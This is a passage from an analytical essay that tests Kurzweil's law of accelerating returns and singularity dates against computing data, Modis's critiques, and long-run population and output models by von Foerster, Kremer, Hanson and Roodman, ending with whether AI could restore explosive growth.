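The two resources in the fifth premise are the growing stock of tools, such as the computers that engineers use to design new computers, and variety. Variety comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. These are reasons to think ideas won't run out, but factories, electricity and investors' money still could. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation. He expects this to become an issue "within a couple of centuries", but not in this century.

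### A rupture without a break in the curve

Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures "the fabric of human history". He sees no mathematical discontinuity in this change, and says growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. More than twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend the change, and describes the event as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and expand their intelligence by a factor of millions.

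Kurzweil also rejects Vinge's view that nobody can see past the singularity. He argues that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards, and that they will understand more as they merge with their machines. But he agrees with Vinge that progress will become too fast for anyone without such enhancements to follow.

Kurzweil's singularity is hard to date because his curve of technological change is smooth. He has to choose a level at which change counts as a rupture, and a different choice would move the date by years or decades. Vinge's version, by contrast, begins with an event, the arrival of a superhuman mind.

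### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known figure in the 2001 essay is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so it is 2 times the 2000 rate after ten years, 4 times after twenty and 1,024 times after a hundred. Applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Kurzweil evidently used this method, because it also produces his claim that the first hundred years' worth of progress will take only 25 years. But it overstates progress, because the rate reaches those values only at the end of each decade. If the rate grows continuously, still doubling every decade, the century sees about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred years' worth takes 30 years.

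The correction hardly matters, since 14,800 years would be astonishing too. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil never says how to measure progress. If the rate of progress doubled every decade throughout the twentieth century, everything achieved between 1900 and 1950 would equal about five months of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil equates the whole century's progress with about 25 years at that rate, which implies slower doubling in the past, but even then the first half of the century would equal only about three years. Gordon's account of how much American life changed in those decades makes such a low figure very hard to believe.

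Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade also fits the evidence poorly after 2000. It implies that the years from 2000 to 2026 brought 73 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and that the current rate is six times as high. Yet total factor productivity in the United States grew more slowly in the decade to 2014 than in the decade before. That measure misses much, but Kurzweil offers no better one for technology as a whole.

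Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, equates the progress of the twentieth century with twenty years at the pace of 2000, and expects the same amount in the next fourteen years and again in the following seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, raises the common objection that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". The objection fails because a rate that doubles every decade produces periods of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and add up without limit. If every period were half as long as the last, infinitely many would indeed be over by 2028, but Kurzweil's rounded numbers only resemble the start of such a hyperbolic series.

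### The model

The essay includes a simple mathematical model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, so V = C₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V, so dW/dt = C₂V. Writing k for C₁C₂ gives

dW/dt = kW, and so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. To make it faster, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. More spending means more computers, and these add to knowledge faster:

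dW/dt = k · e^(gt) · W, and so W = W₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The growth rate of W is now k · e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially, so W is a double exponential. Kurzweil's essay instead gives the formula V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where the Cs are constants. Multiplying the exponents turns this into an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. His algebra is wrong, but his conclusion does follow from his assumptions.

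The assumptions are more doubtful than the algebra. Kurzweil calls V = C₁W conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. But if V were proportional to W², knowledge would grow as dW/dt = kW² even without extra spending, and would become infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity he says he doesn't predict. If the exponent on W were 0.8, about what Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest for chip research, knowledge would eventually grow as an ordinary exponential, at five times the growth rate of spending. Only an exponent of exactly 1 gives the double exponential, and Kurzweil doesn't show in the essay why it should have that value.

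The model also fits badly with Kurzweil's own data. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises at the same percentage rate as spending. In the curve he fits to the twentieth century, the growth rate rises by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the century. The American economy grew more than twentyfold in that time, and spending on computing must have grown far more, since the industry started from a few tabulating machines. With realistic spending, the model predicts much sharper acceleration than Kurzweil found. Something must have held growth back, and an obvious candidate is that research problems became harder.

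### The fitted curve and real computers

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart the points bent upwards, and he fitted them with this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
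| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The last row contradicts Kurzweil's statement that physical limits won't matter this century. To stay on the curve in 2100, $1,000 would have to buy about 46,000 tonnes of matter, all of it computing at Lloyd's limit.

The upward bend in the historical data may also have a simpler cause, a single switch from slow to fast growth around 1940. Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's rough estimate is tenfold for the whole century before the Second World War. Nordhaus also counted the wages of the people who worked the machines, which may explain part of the difference. If his estimate is closer to the truth, growth stayed roughly steady after the switch. A chart of the whole period would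 still bend upwards, but it would not show that growth would keep speeding up.

Computers have fallen behind the curve since 2000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 165 trillion of the 16-bit operations common in AI. That is between 5 × 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, so the curve for 2023 is 100 to 200 times too high. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would narrow the gap to a factor of 60 to 120.

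Kurzweil could defend his 2023 figure by adjusting it for neural-network calculation, but the adjustment is hard to justify. His figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation a neural network needs, which he thought would cost at least 100 times less than conventional calculation, particularly on partly analogue circuits. Dividing the 2023 value by 100 gives 10^14, almost exactly what the graphics card delivers. But the card's 16-bit operations are already neural-network calculations, and cheap analogue chips of the kind he had in mind have not replaced digital ones. The curve also matched ordinary computers in 2000 without any adjustment, since a home computer then performed roughly a billion operations a second, so adjusting only the later years would be inconsistent.

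Kurzweil's own recent figures fall well short of his 2001 curve. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. The 2001 curve implies an increase of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, which is about twenty times as much. By his own account, the doubling time for price-performance has lengthened from a year in 2001, when he thought it was still falling, to about sixteen months.

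The chart in the 2024 book covers 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. It doesn't support the double exponential that he put at the centre of the law.

### The chart of paradigm shifts

The computing data cover about a century, but the law is supposed to cover all of evolution. For the longer period, Kurzweil's 2005 book relies on a chart of milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

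Most of the data came from Theodore Modis, who was unhappy with how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of the book, Modis (2006) explains that he collected lists of milestones from various specialists but failed to keep them independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, and Modis added the dates. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with its original dates. According to Modis, Kurzweil then counted the average of thirteen of these lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

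Better sources might not have helped, because hindsight alone could produce the pattern. People remember recent events in more detail, so they tend to list many milestones from the last century and few from any given million years of prehistory. Modis combined 302 milestones into 28 clusters, the first 15.5 billion years before 2000 and the last five years before it. On average, each is a little under half as old as the one before. Such a list always seems to converge on the date it was compiled, and a careful scholar in 1500 might have produced a similar chart converging on 1500. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis raises the possibility that there has been no acceleration at all, and recalls a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet.

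The milestones also follow only the line of descent that led to humans. Bacteria have existed for billions of years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria. A chart of the events that led to the modern elephant or orchid would not include the printing press, and its last few thousand years would be nearly empty.

Even if the chart is accurate, it doesn't match the law. Kurzweil says that the time between paradigm shifts currently halves every decade. At that rate, the interval would shrink from a billion years to about four in 28 halvings, or 280 years. On the chart, this takes billions of years. The long record is much closer to hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil can say that the halving was once much slower, but a halving time that keeps shrinking in this way makes growth hyperbolic. The chart therefore either exaggerates the acceleration or supports a mathematical singularity that he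 rejects.

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the 28 clusters. The exponential, a function of the number of milestones rather than calendar time, put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 a new one would appear every six days, and less than a year later change would become infinite. The logistic put the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* revisits the forecasts with twenty more years of data and finds that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 appeared. Modis thinks the milestone the logistic predicts around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

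Modis is judging his own forecast here, and someone else might count the rise of deep learning after 2012 as a milestone as important as the internet. But nobody could find a milestone of that importance every six days since 2022, so the exponential fit has clearly failed, although this doesn't make the logistic fit right.

### Modis's case for a ceiling

Kurzweil accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve, and even that the whole series will eventually level off. He expects this to happen so long after the singularity that it makes no practical difference. Modis replies that a series of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

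This is a serious objection, because a steady supply of new paradigms isn't enough to keep growth exponential. If each paradigm lasts twenty years and raises performance a thousandfold, performance doubles every two years for as long as the series continues. But if the gains shrink from 1,000-fold to 500-fold to 250-fold and so on, growth fades away after about ten paradigms, even though a new one still arrives every twenty years. Modis's examples, however, have clear limits, since the number of stable elements is finite and so is the number of places in Italy that need a railway. The physical limit for computing is far higher than anything engineers have reached.

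Modis has a poor record of predicting ceilings. In 2012 he expected three more generations of Moore's law to raise the number of transistors on a chip less than eightfold. Nvidia's leading consumer graphics chip had 3.5 billion transistors that year and about 92 billion in 2025, 26 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people for about a decade before growing again. There was no such lull, and 76% of the world's population is now online.

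He also argued that product cycles are longest at the midpoint of the larger S-curve and shorten as a technology nears exhaustion. Since Windows XP had gone the longest before its successor appeared, he concluded that Windows was 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. Windows 10 later went even longer than XP before it was succeeded.

Growth in transistor counts has slowed, as Modis predicted, to a doubling every 2.8 years in the graphics-card example, but he underestimated each time how much growth remained. His general estimate of how far a trend can rise after Kurzweil's "knee" also changed, from less than a hundredfold in the 2006 review to about tenfold six years later.

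Modis's explanation of the double exponential is more useful. Kurzweil divides a computer's performance by its price, and Modis argues that both follow S-curves, so their ratio need not keep growing faster. If performance rises by 30% a year and the price falls by 20%, performance per dollar grows by 62.5% a year, and this rate stays the same as long as the other two do. If prices start falling after performance has started improving, the rate rises temporarily, and a chart of that period would bend upwards.

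### Where the next paradigm comes from

The law depends most heavily on the premise that a new paradigm will arrive when the old one reaches its limits, which Kurzweil assumes instead of deriving. His evidence is that this has already happened at least four times in computing. He also argues that pressure to find a new paradigm builds as the current one nears its limits. Chip companies do face this pressure, since they lose customers if they fall behind, but it only explains why people search for a successor. Whether they find one depends on what is physically possible and how much it costs.

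Passenger travel shows how a series of successive technologies can end. Railways replaced coaches on long routes, aircraft later replaced many trains, and jets replaced propeller aircraft in the 1950s and 1960s. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, showed that the next step, supersonic airliners, worked. But it cost too much to run, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement. Extrapolating a law of accelerating returns from the history of travel up to 1960 would have led to badly wrong predictions. Computing seems to follow such a law partly because it is one of the technologies in which successors did arrive.

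Kurzweil has narrowed the law, perhaps for this reason. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology" and to every true evolutionary process. In 2024 he described it as a tendency of information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower law fits the evidence better, but it gives less reason to expect energy, housing or transport to change at the same speed.

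Kurzweil's forecast for the sixth paradigm has not yet come true. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but the main processors are still silicon chips with essentially one layer of transistors. Most of the recent improvement in AI hardware came from rearranging those transistors to suit neural networks.

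A supporter could call specialized AI chips the sixth paradigm. Kurzweil defines a paradigm only as a method or approach to solving a problem, so the label isn't clearly wrong. But if supporters can name the new paradigm after seeing where growth came from, the claim that a new paradigm always takes over is almost impossible to refute.

### Allen's complexity brake

Faster hardware doesn't produce intelligence by itself, as Kurzweil says in the 2001 essay. There he calls copying the design of the human brain the "most compelling" way to obtain the software. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to scan living brains from the inside by 2030.

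Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Human-level AI requires software, which could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, because researchers have barely begun.

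Allen thought such an acceleration unlikely because of what he called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialized theories they need, so each further step takes more work. In the idea production equation, this is a reason to expect φ below 1. It also contradicts Kurzweil's first premise, that the results of each stage make the next stage faster.

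Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, and Kurzweil argued that removing the repetition leaves far less. He had made the same argument a year earlier in a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes in that dispute. Because the genome has to describe the whole body, he reasoned, the brain's basic design must be simpler than it looks, with the same circuit patterns repeated many times.

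The arithmetic partly supports Kurzweil. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and listing them all would take roughly 460 trillion bytes, nine million times as much as the compressed genome. The genome therefore can't specify them one by one. But short instructions can produce results that are very hard to reverse-engineer, and much of what an adult brain can do comes from years of learning. Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody can read the brain's design from the genome. The genome's small size shows that a compact description of how to grow a brain exists, but not how long scientists would take to understand the brain.

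Much of this dispute has since become moot, because companies built today's AI by training large neural networks on text and other data, without first working out how the brain does the same things. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not prevent progress by Allen's third route, building from scratch. Kurzweil was also wrong about which route was most promising, though he had considered the successful one. The 2001 essay gives a fair description of how companies train language models when it predicts that computers will be able to read and model what they have read by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

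### 2029, 2045 and the earlier predictions

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a text conversation. In 2005 he set the singularity at 2045. His 2024 book repeats both dates and says the world has "kept on schedule".

The 2029 forecast has held up well. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, and 73% of the time they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on a stricter version of the test, in which the judges interview each candidate for two hours. Kurzweil notes that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, since instantly solving every mathematical problem would give it away. Today's models may be close to passing, but that would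 show less than he once supposed, because a model can imitate conversation very well without matching people at everything else.

The date of 2045 has a weaker basis. Kurzweil chose it in 2005 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, those bought each year would perform 10^35 calculations a second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. But $1,000 bought only about 10^14 in 2023. If that figure doubled every sixteen months, it would reach about 10^19 in 2045, ten million times less than he assumed, and 10^26 in about 2076.

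Better software could close the gap. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they recently have, they would make up a factor of ten million in about fifteen years. This might justify the same date, but Kurzweil originally based that date on an argument about hardware, and the argument about software is supported by a much shorter record.

Some of his shorter-term forecasts from 2001 can already be checked:

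| Forecast in the 2001 essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for one brain, by 2010 | The fastest reached this peak speed in 2012 |
| Personal computers match one brain by around 2020 | $1,000 bought about 1/200 of this in 2023 |
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts still rise, more slowly, but the cost of making each transistor has stopped falling |
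| Computers read and model text by the second decade of the century | Language models did this increasingly well from about 2018 |

The supercomputer forecast was two years off, which is very good for a forecast made nine years ahead. However, it was helped by governments spending more to build larger machines. The personal-computer forecast is a more direct test of price-performance, and it failed by a wide margin.

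Kurzweil has rated his wider record of predictions more favorably than outside assessors have. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to assess predictions for the same year, and they found roughly as many wrong as right. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half plainly false. Volunteers can misjudge technologies they don't know well, but they had less reason than Kurzweil to rate the predictions generously.

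The gap exists partly because many of the predictions are vague. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses his forecast that computers would disappear by 2010, which was false if taken literally and true but hardly bold if he meant only that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular. The article concludes that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

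This criticism is fair for many of Kurzweil's descriptions of daily life, but not for his figures for computing power, which are precise enough to test. Those figures support a long exponential trend, whose doubling time has recently grown longer. His forecast for 2029 may also come true, but the evidence for it comes mainly from what AI systems can now do, and very little comes from the law of accelerating returns, which has supposedly governed evolution since the first cells.

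## Acceleration in the long history of population and output

Kurzweil's chart of milestones depends on which events people choose to list. Population and economic output are a better test of whether acceleration is older than computers, because someone could in principle have counted them. The best-known attempt to extrapolate them predicted that population would become infinite on a date that has now passed.

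### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that human populations grow differently from others. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

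N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola c/(t_c − t). Its typical error was about 7%. N becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error on that date was five and a half years, so naming the day was a joke. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020).

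| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year | about 2% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s. Population was already above the formula's figure then, so the slower growth took roughly twenty years to show in the total.

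Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast fairly safe because it extended the period covered by their evidence by only 4%. On their curve, though, population doubled just under five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. Any hyperbolic forecast has this problem, since nearly all of the predicted growth falls in the last few decades before the critical date. The formula also fails for the distant past, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

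### Why the trend broke

Some reports on the anniversary, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), describe the forecast as exponential growth. Exponential growth at the 1960s rate of 2% a year would have been much slower than the forecast, producing about 11 billion people by 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, which is below even that level.

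The break came from the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, and population grows quickly until birth rates fall too. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, the population boom happened because more children survived, not because people had more of them. Once parents could expect their children to live, they had fewer, and contraception and the move to cities strengthened the trend. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two.

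In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues called for cutting the birth rate by about half, and discussed heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate later fell by half, mostly without such measures, although China's government used a great deal of coercion.

The formula could not have held much longer even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children. The Hutterites, a North American religious community whose women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, grew by about 4% a year. For the formula to hold, the world's population would have had to grow faster than that from about 2002. Falling death rates can't make up the difference, because once nearly every child survives, further declines add little to growth.

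### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic population growth that needs only two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. The second, which follows Thomas Malthus, is that better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer. Population grows until income per person is back where it started.

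Let p be population, A the level of technology and β the share of output that goes to landowners, which Kremer puts at no more than about a third. The two assumptions then give:

growth rate of A = g × p

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / β

The constant g measures how inventive each person is. If β is a third, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Combining the two equations gives a population growth rate of (g/β) × p. Because this rate is proportional to population itself, growth is hyperbolic.

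This simple version assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find, which is doubtful. Kremer shows that the result holds under a weaker assumption. In the notation of the idea production equation, population growth still accelerates if the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is greater than land's share, β. Inventions can become harder to make, as long as each one supports enough extra people to look for the next. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the return for the modern American economy is about a third. If land's share is also a third, growth is on the border between exponential and hyperbolic. A smaller share for land, which Kremer thinks likely, would make growth hyperbolic.

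Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population since one million BC. He found that each additional billion people was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in the annual population growth rate. At today's population, this relationship would imply growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

Kremer had expected such a break. As population rises, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes start to rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and education costs more. The model can therefore account for both the acceleration and its end. However, Kremer chose his assumption about fertility already knowing that fertility had fallen, so explaining the end of the acceleration is weaker evidence for the model.

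His most original evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming, with 0.36 people per square kilometre, while Australia had hunter-gatherers, with 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. A random ranking of the five regions by technology would match their ranking by land area once in 120 times.

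But five regions are a small sample, and larger regions have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more possible inventors. When Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's population density, it predicted only about a sixth of the density recorded for the Americas.

### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history differently. In his account, growth does not speed up continuously. The economy grows exponentially for a long time, then switches to a new way of growing with a much shorter doubling time. The draft he revised in May 2000 describes world output since two million BC with three such modes:

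| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the change from farming to industry is gradual and was still under way then.

Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. A new mode then starts as a small, fast-growing sector and eventually dominates the economy. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode brings a similar change, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Some of the dates he calculates for when this might happen have already passed, but he thinks a transition is likely within the next century.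 In the more cautious final version of the paper, Hanson says the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

This caution is justified, since two transitions are very little evidence about a third. Growth since 2000 also contradicts part of the model. On Hanson's figures, world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, on its way to 11%. Instead, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. If industry is a mode of its own, it seems to have settled at a much slower rate than he estimated.

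### Ten thousand simulated histories

In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, returned to the idea of continuous acceleration but added randomness to the model. A smooth curve cannot account for disruptions such as the Black Death or the world wars. In Roodman's model, the growth of world output depends on the current level of output and on random shocks, and each shock also affects later output.

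Roodman's data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. The first figure, $1.6 billion, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. After fitting the model, he used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. In a few of them output becomes infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000. In a later comment on the data published online, he put the strength of the feedback at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. This is well below the 100% in Kremer's simple version, but enough for output to become infinite at a finite date.

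When the model started from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it would never happen was practically zero. These figures hold only if the model is right, and Roodman gives good reasons to think it isn't. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a certain date and compared the next figure with the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

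The gap has probably widened. On the smooth curve that leads to 2047, output grows tenfold between 2007 and 2037, or 8% a year. Nearly two thirds of the way through that period, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year.

Roodman doesn't treat infinity as a forecast. New methods take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite. In another version of the model, growth uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable, so booms and slumps could both be far larger than people expect. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't support 2047 or any other date.

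### How much of the record is guesswork

All these studies depend on estimates for periods when hardly anyone counted people. Kremer took most of his from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't pulled their numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." The economic historian Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from what they believed about its economy, which makes the figures poor evidence about economic growth.

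Agreement between studies is weak evidence that their figures are right, because they share sources. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population figures from Kremer. The early output figures are even less independent. Hanson (2000) explains that the economist Brad DeLong found a simple relation between population growth and income per person in the century to 1950, then used it to estimate incomes in earlier periods. The ancient output figures are therefore largely population guesses converted by a formula.

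Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines both the old estimates and newer archaeological data, and finds very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. It traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

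The early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer uses 170 million, which makes growth about twice as fast in the next 1,600 years as in the previous 10,000. If the true figure was 277 million, the two rates were equal. An alternative series in his appendix puts it at 300 million, in which case growth slowed.

Kremer's statistical result also depends heavily on the last two centuries. In his basic calculation, population explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but the share fell to 62% when he gave more weight to longer periods. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from different stretches of history and gets different dates for infinite output. Data from the first five centuries AD put it between 1700 and 2000, while data from the next five put it around 2100.

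Some arguments still favour continuous acceleration. A critic replying to Garfinkel points out that a series of jumps has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should be expected to fit better. The critic adds that growth rose gradually after 1500, where the records are best. Growth was certainly much faster in the modern period than before it, and no plausible error in the data could account for the difference. Even if the figure for 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of ten, population grew by an average of less than 0.1% a year over the following ten millennia, compared with about 2% in the 1960s. But the data can't show whether growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before the modern period.

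### A century of steady growth

The economies with the most advanced technology stopped accelerating before world population did. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. If that acceleration had continued, the rate would have passed 3.5% in the twentieth. U.S. growth in income per person has averaged around 2% since 1870, with large swings but no lasting rise, even though the number of researchers has multiplied.

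World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because countries such as Japan and China adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. Such countries can grow quickly until they catch up, after which they depend on new technology, as the leading economies do.

If Kremer is right about the distant past, acceleration lasted for millennia and then ended without a singularity. Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime, and this holds up fairly well here, since families and incomes did change profoundly. But the change began decades before the critical date, and it slowed population growth. The trend's long history did not ensure that it would continue, because it depended on parents having large families, and they stopped doing so within a generation or two.

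The end of acceleration did not bring back the near-stagnant incomes of earlier centuries, since steady growth of 2% a year still doubles incomes every 35 years. But it shows that growth can stop accelerating even while people continue to invent.

### Could machines restore the loop?

In Kremer's account, better technology used to support more people, who produced more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop because in rich societies better technology leads to higher incomes rather than more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, dates the break to around 1960 and considers whether AI could restart the loop. Machines that do research can be added as fast as factories can build computers, whereas human researchers take twenty years to grow up.

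Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that if machines can replace workers almost completely, an economy can invest its output in more machines, which produce more output, and so on. Standard growth models then usually predict explosive growth.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are sensitive to a small change in one parameter. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. Growth slows down if α is slightly below 1 and accelerates without limit if it is slightly above. Land, minerals and energy are hard to multiply, so α is probably below 1.

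This would be decisive if technology did not improve. But if machines also do the research, and research effort rises with output, growth can accelerate with α well below 1. As in Kremer's model, the return to research must exceed the share of output that comes from inputs that cannot be increased. If that return is a third, α need only be above two thirds. Acceleration still depends on machines doing nearly all the work, and on a return to research that economists have measured poorly.

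The long record gives this reply some support, because it is consistent with faster growth whenever better technology produced more inventors. But it can't show that machines will take the inventors' place. World output shows no sign of a restored loop so far, and has grown more slowly in the 2020s than it did between 2000 and 2019.

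## Signs that would tell the possibilities apart

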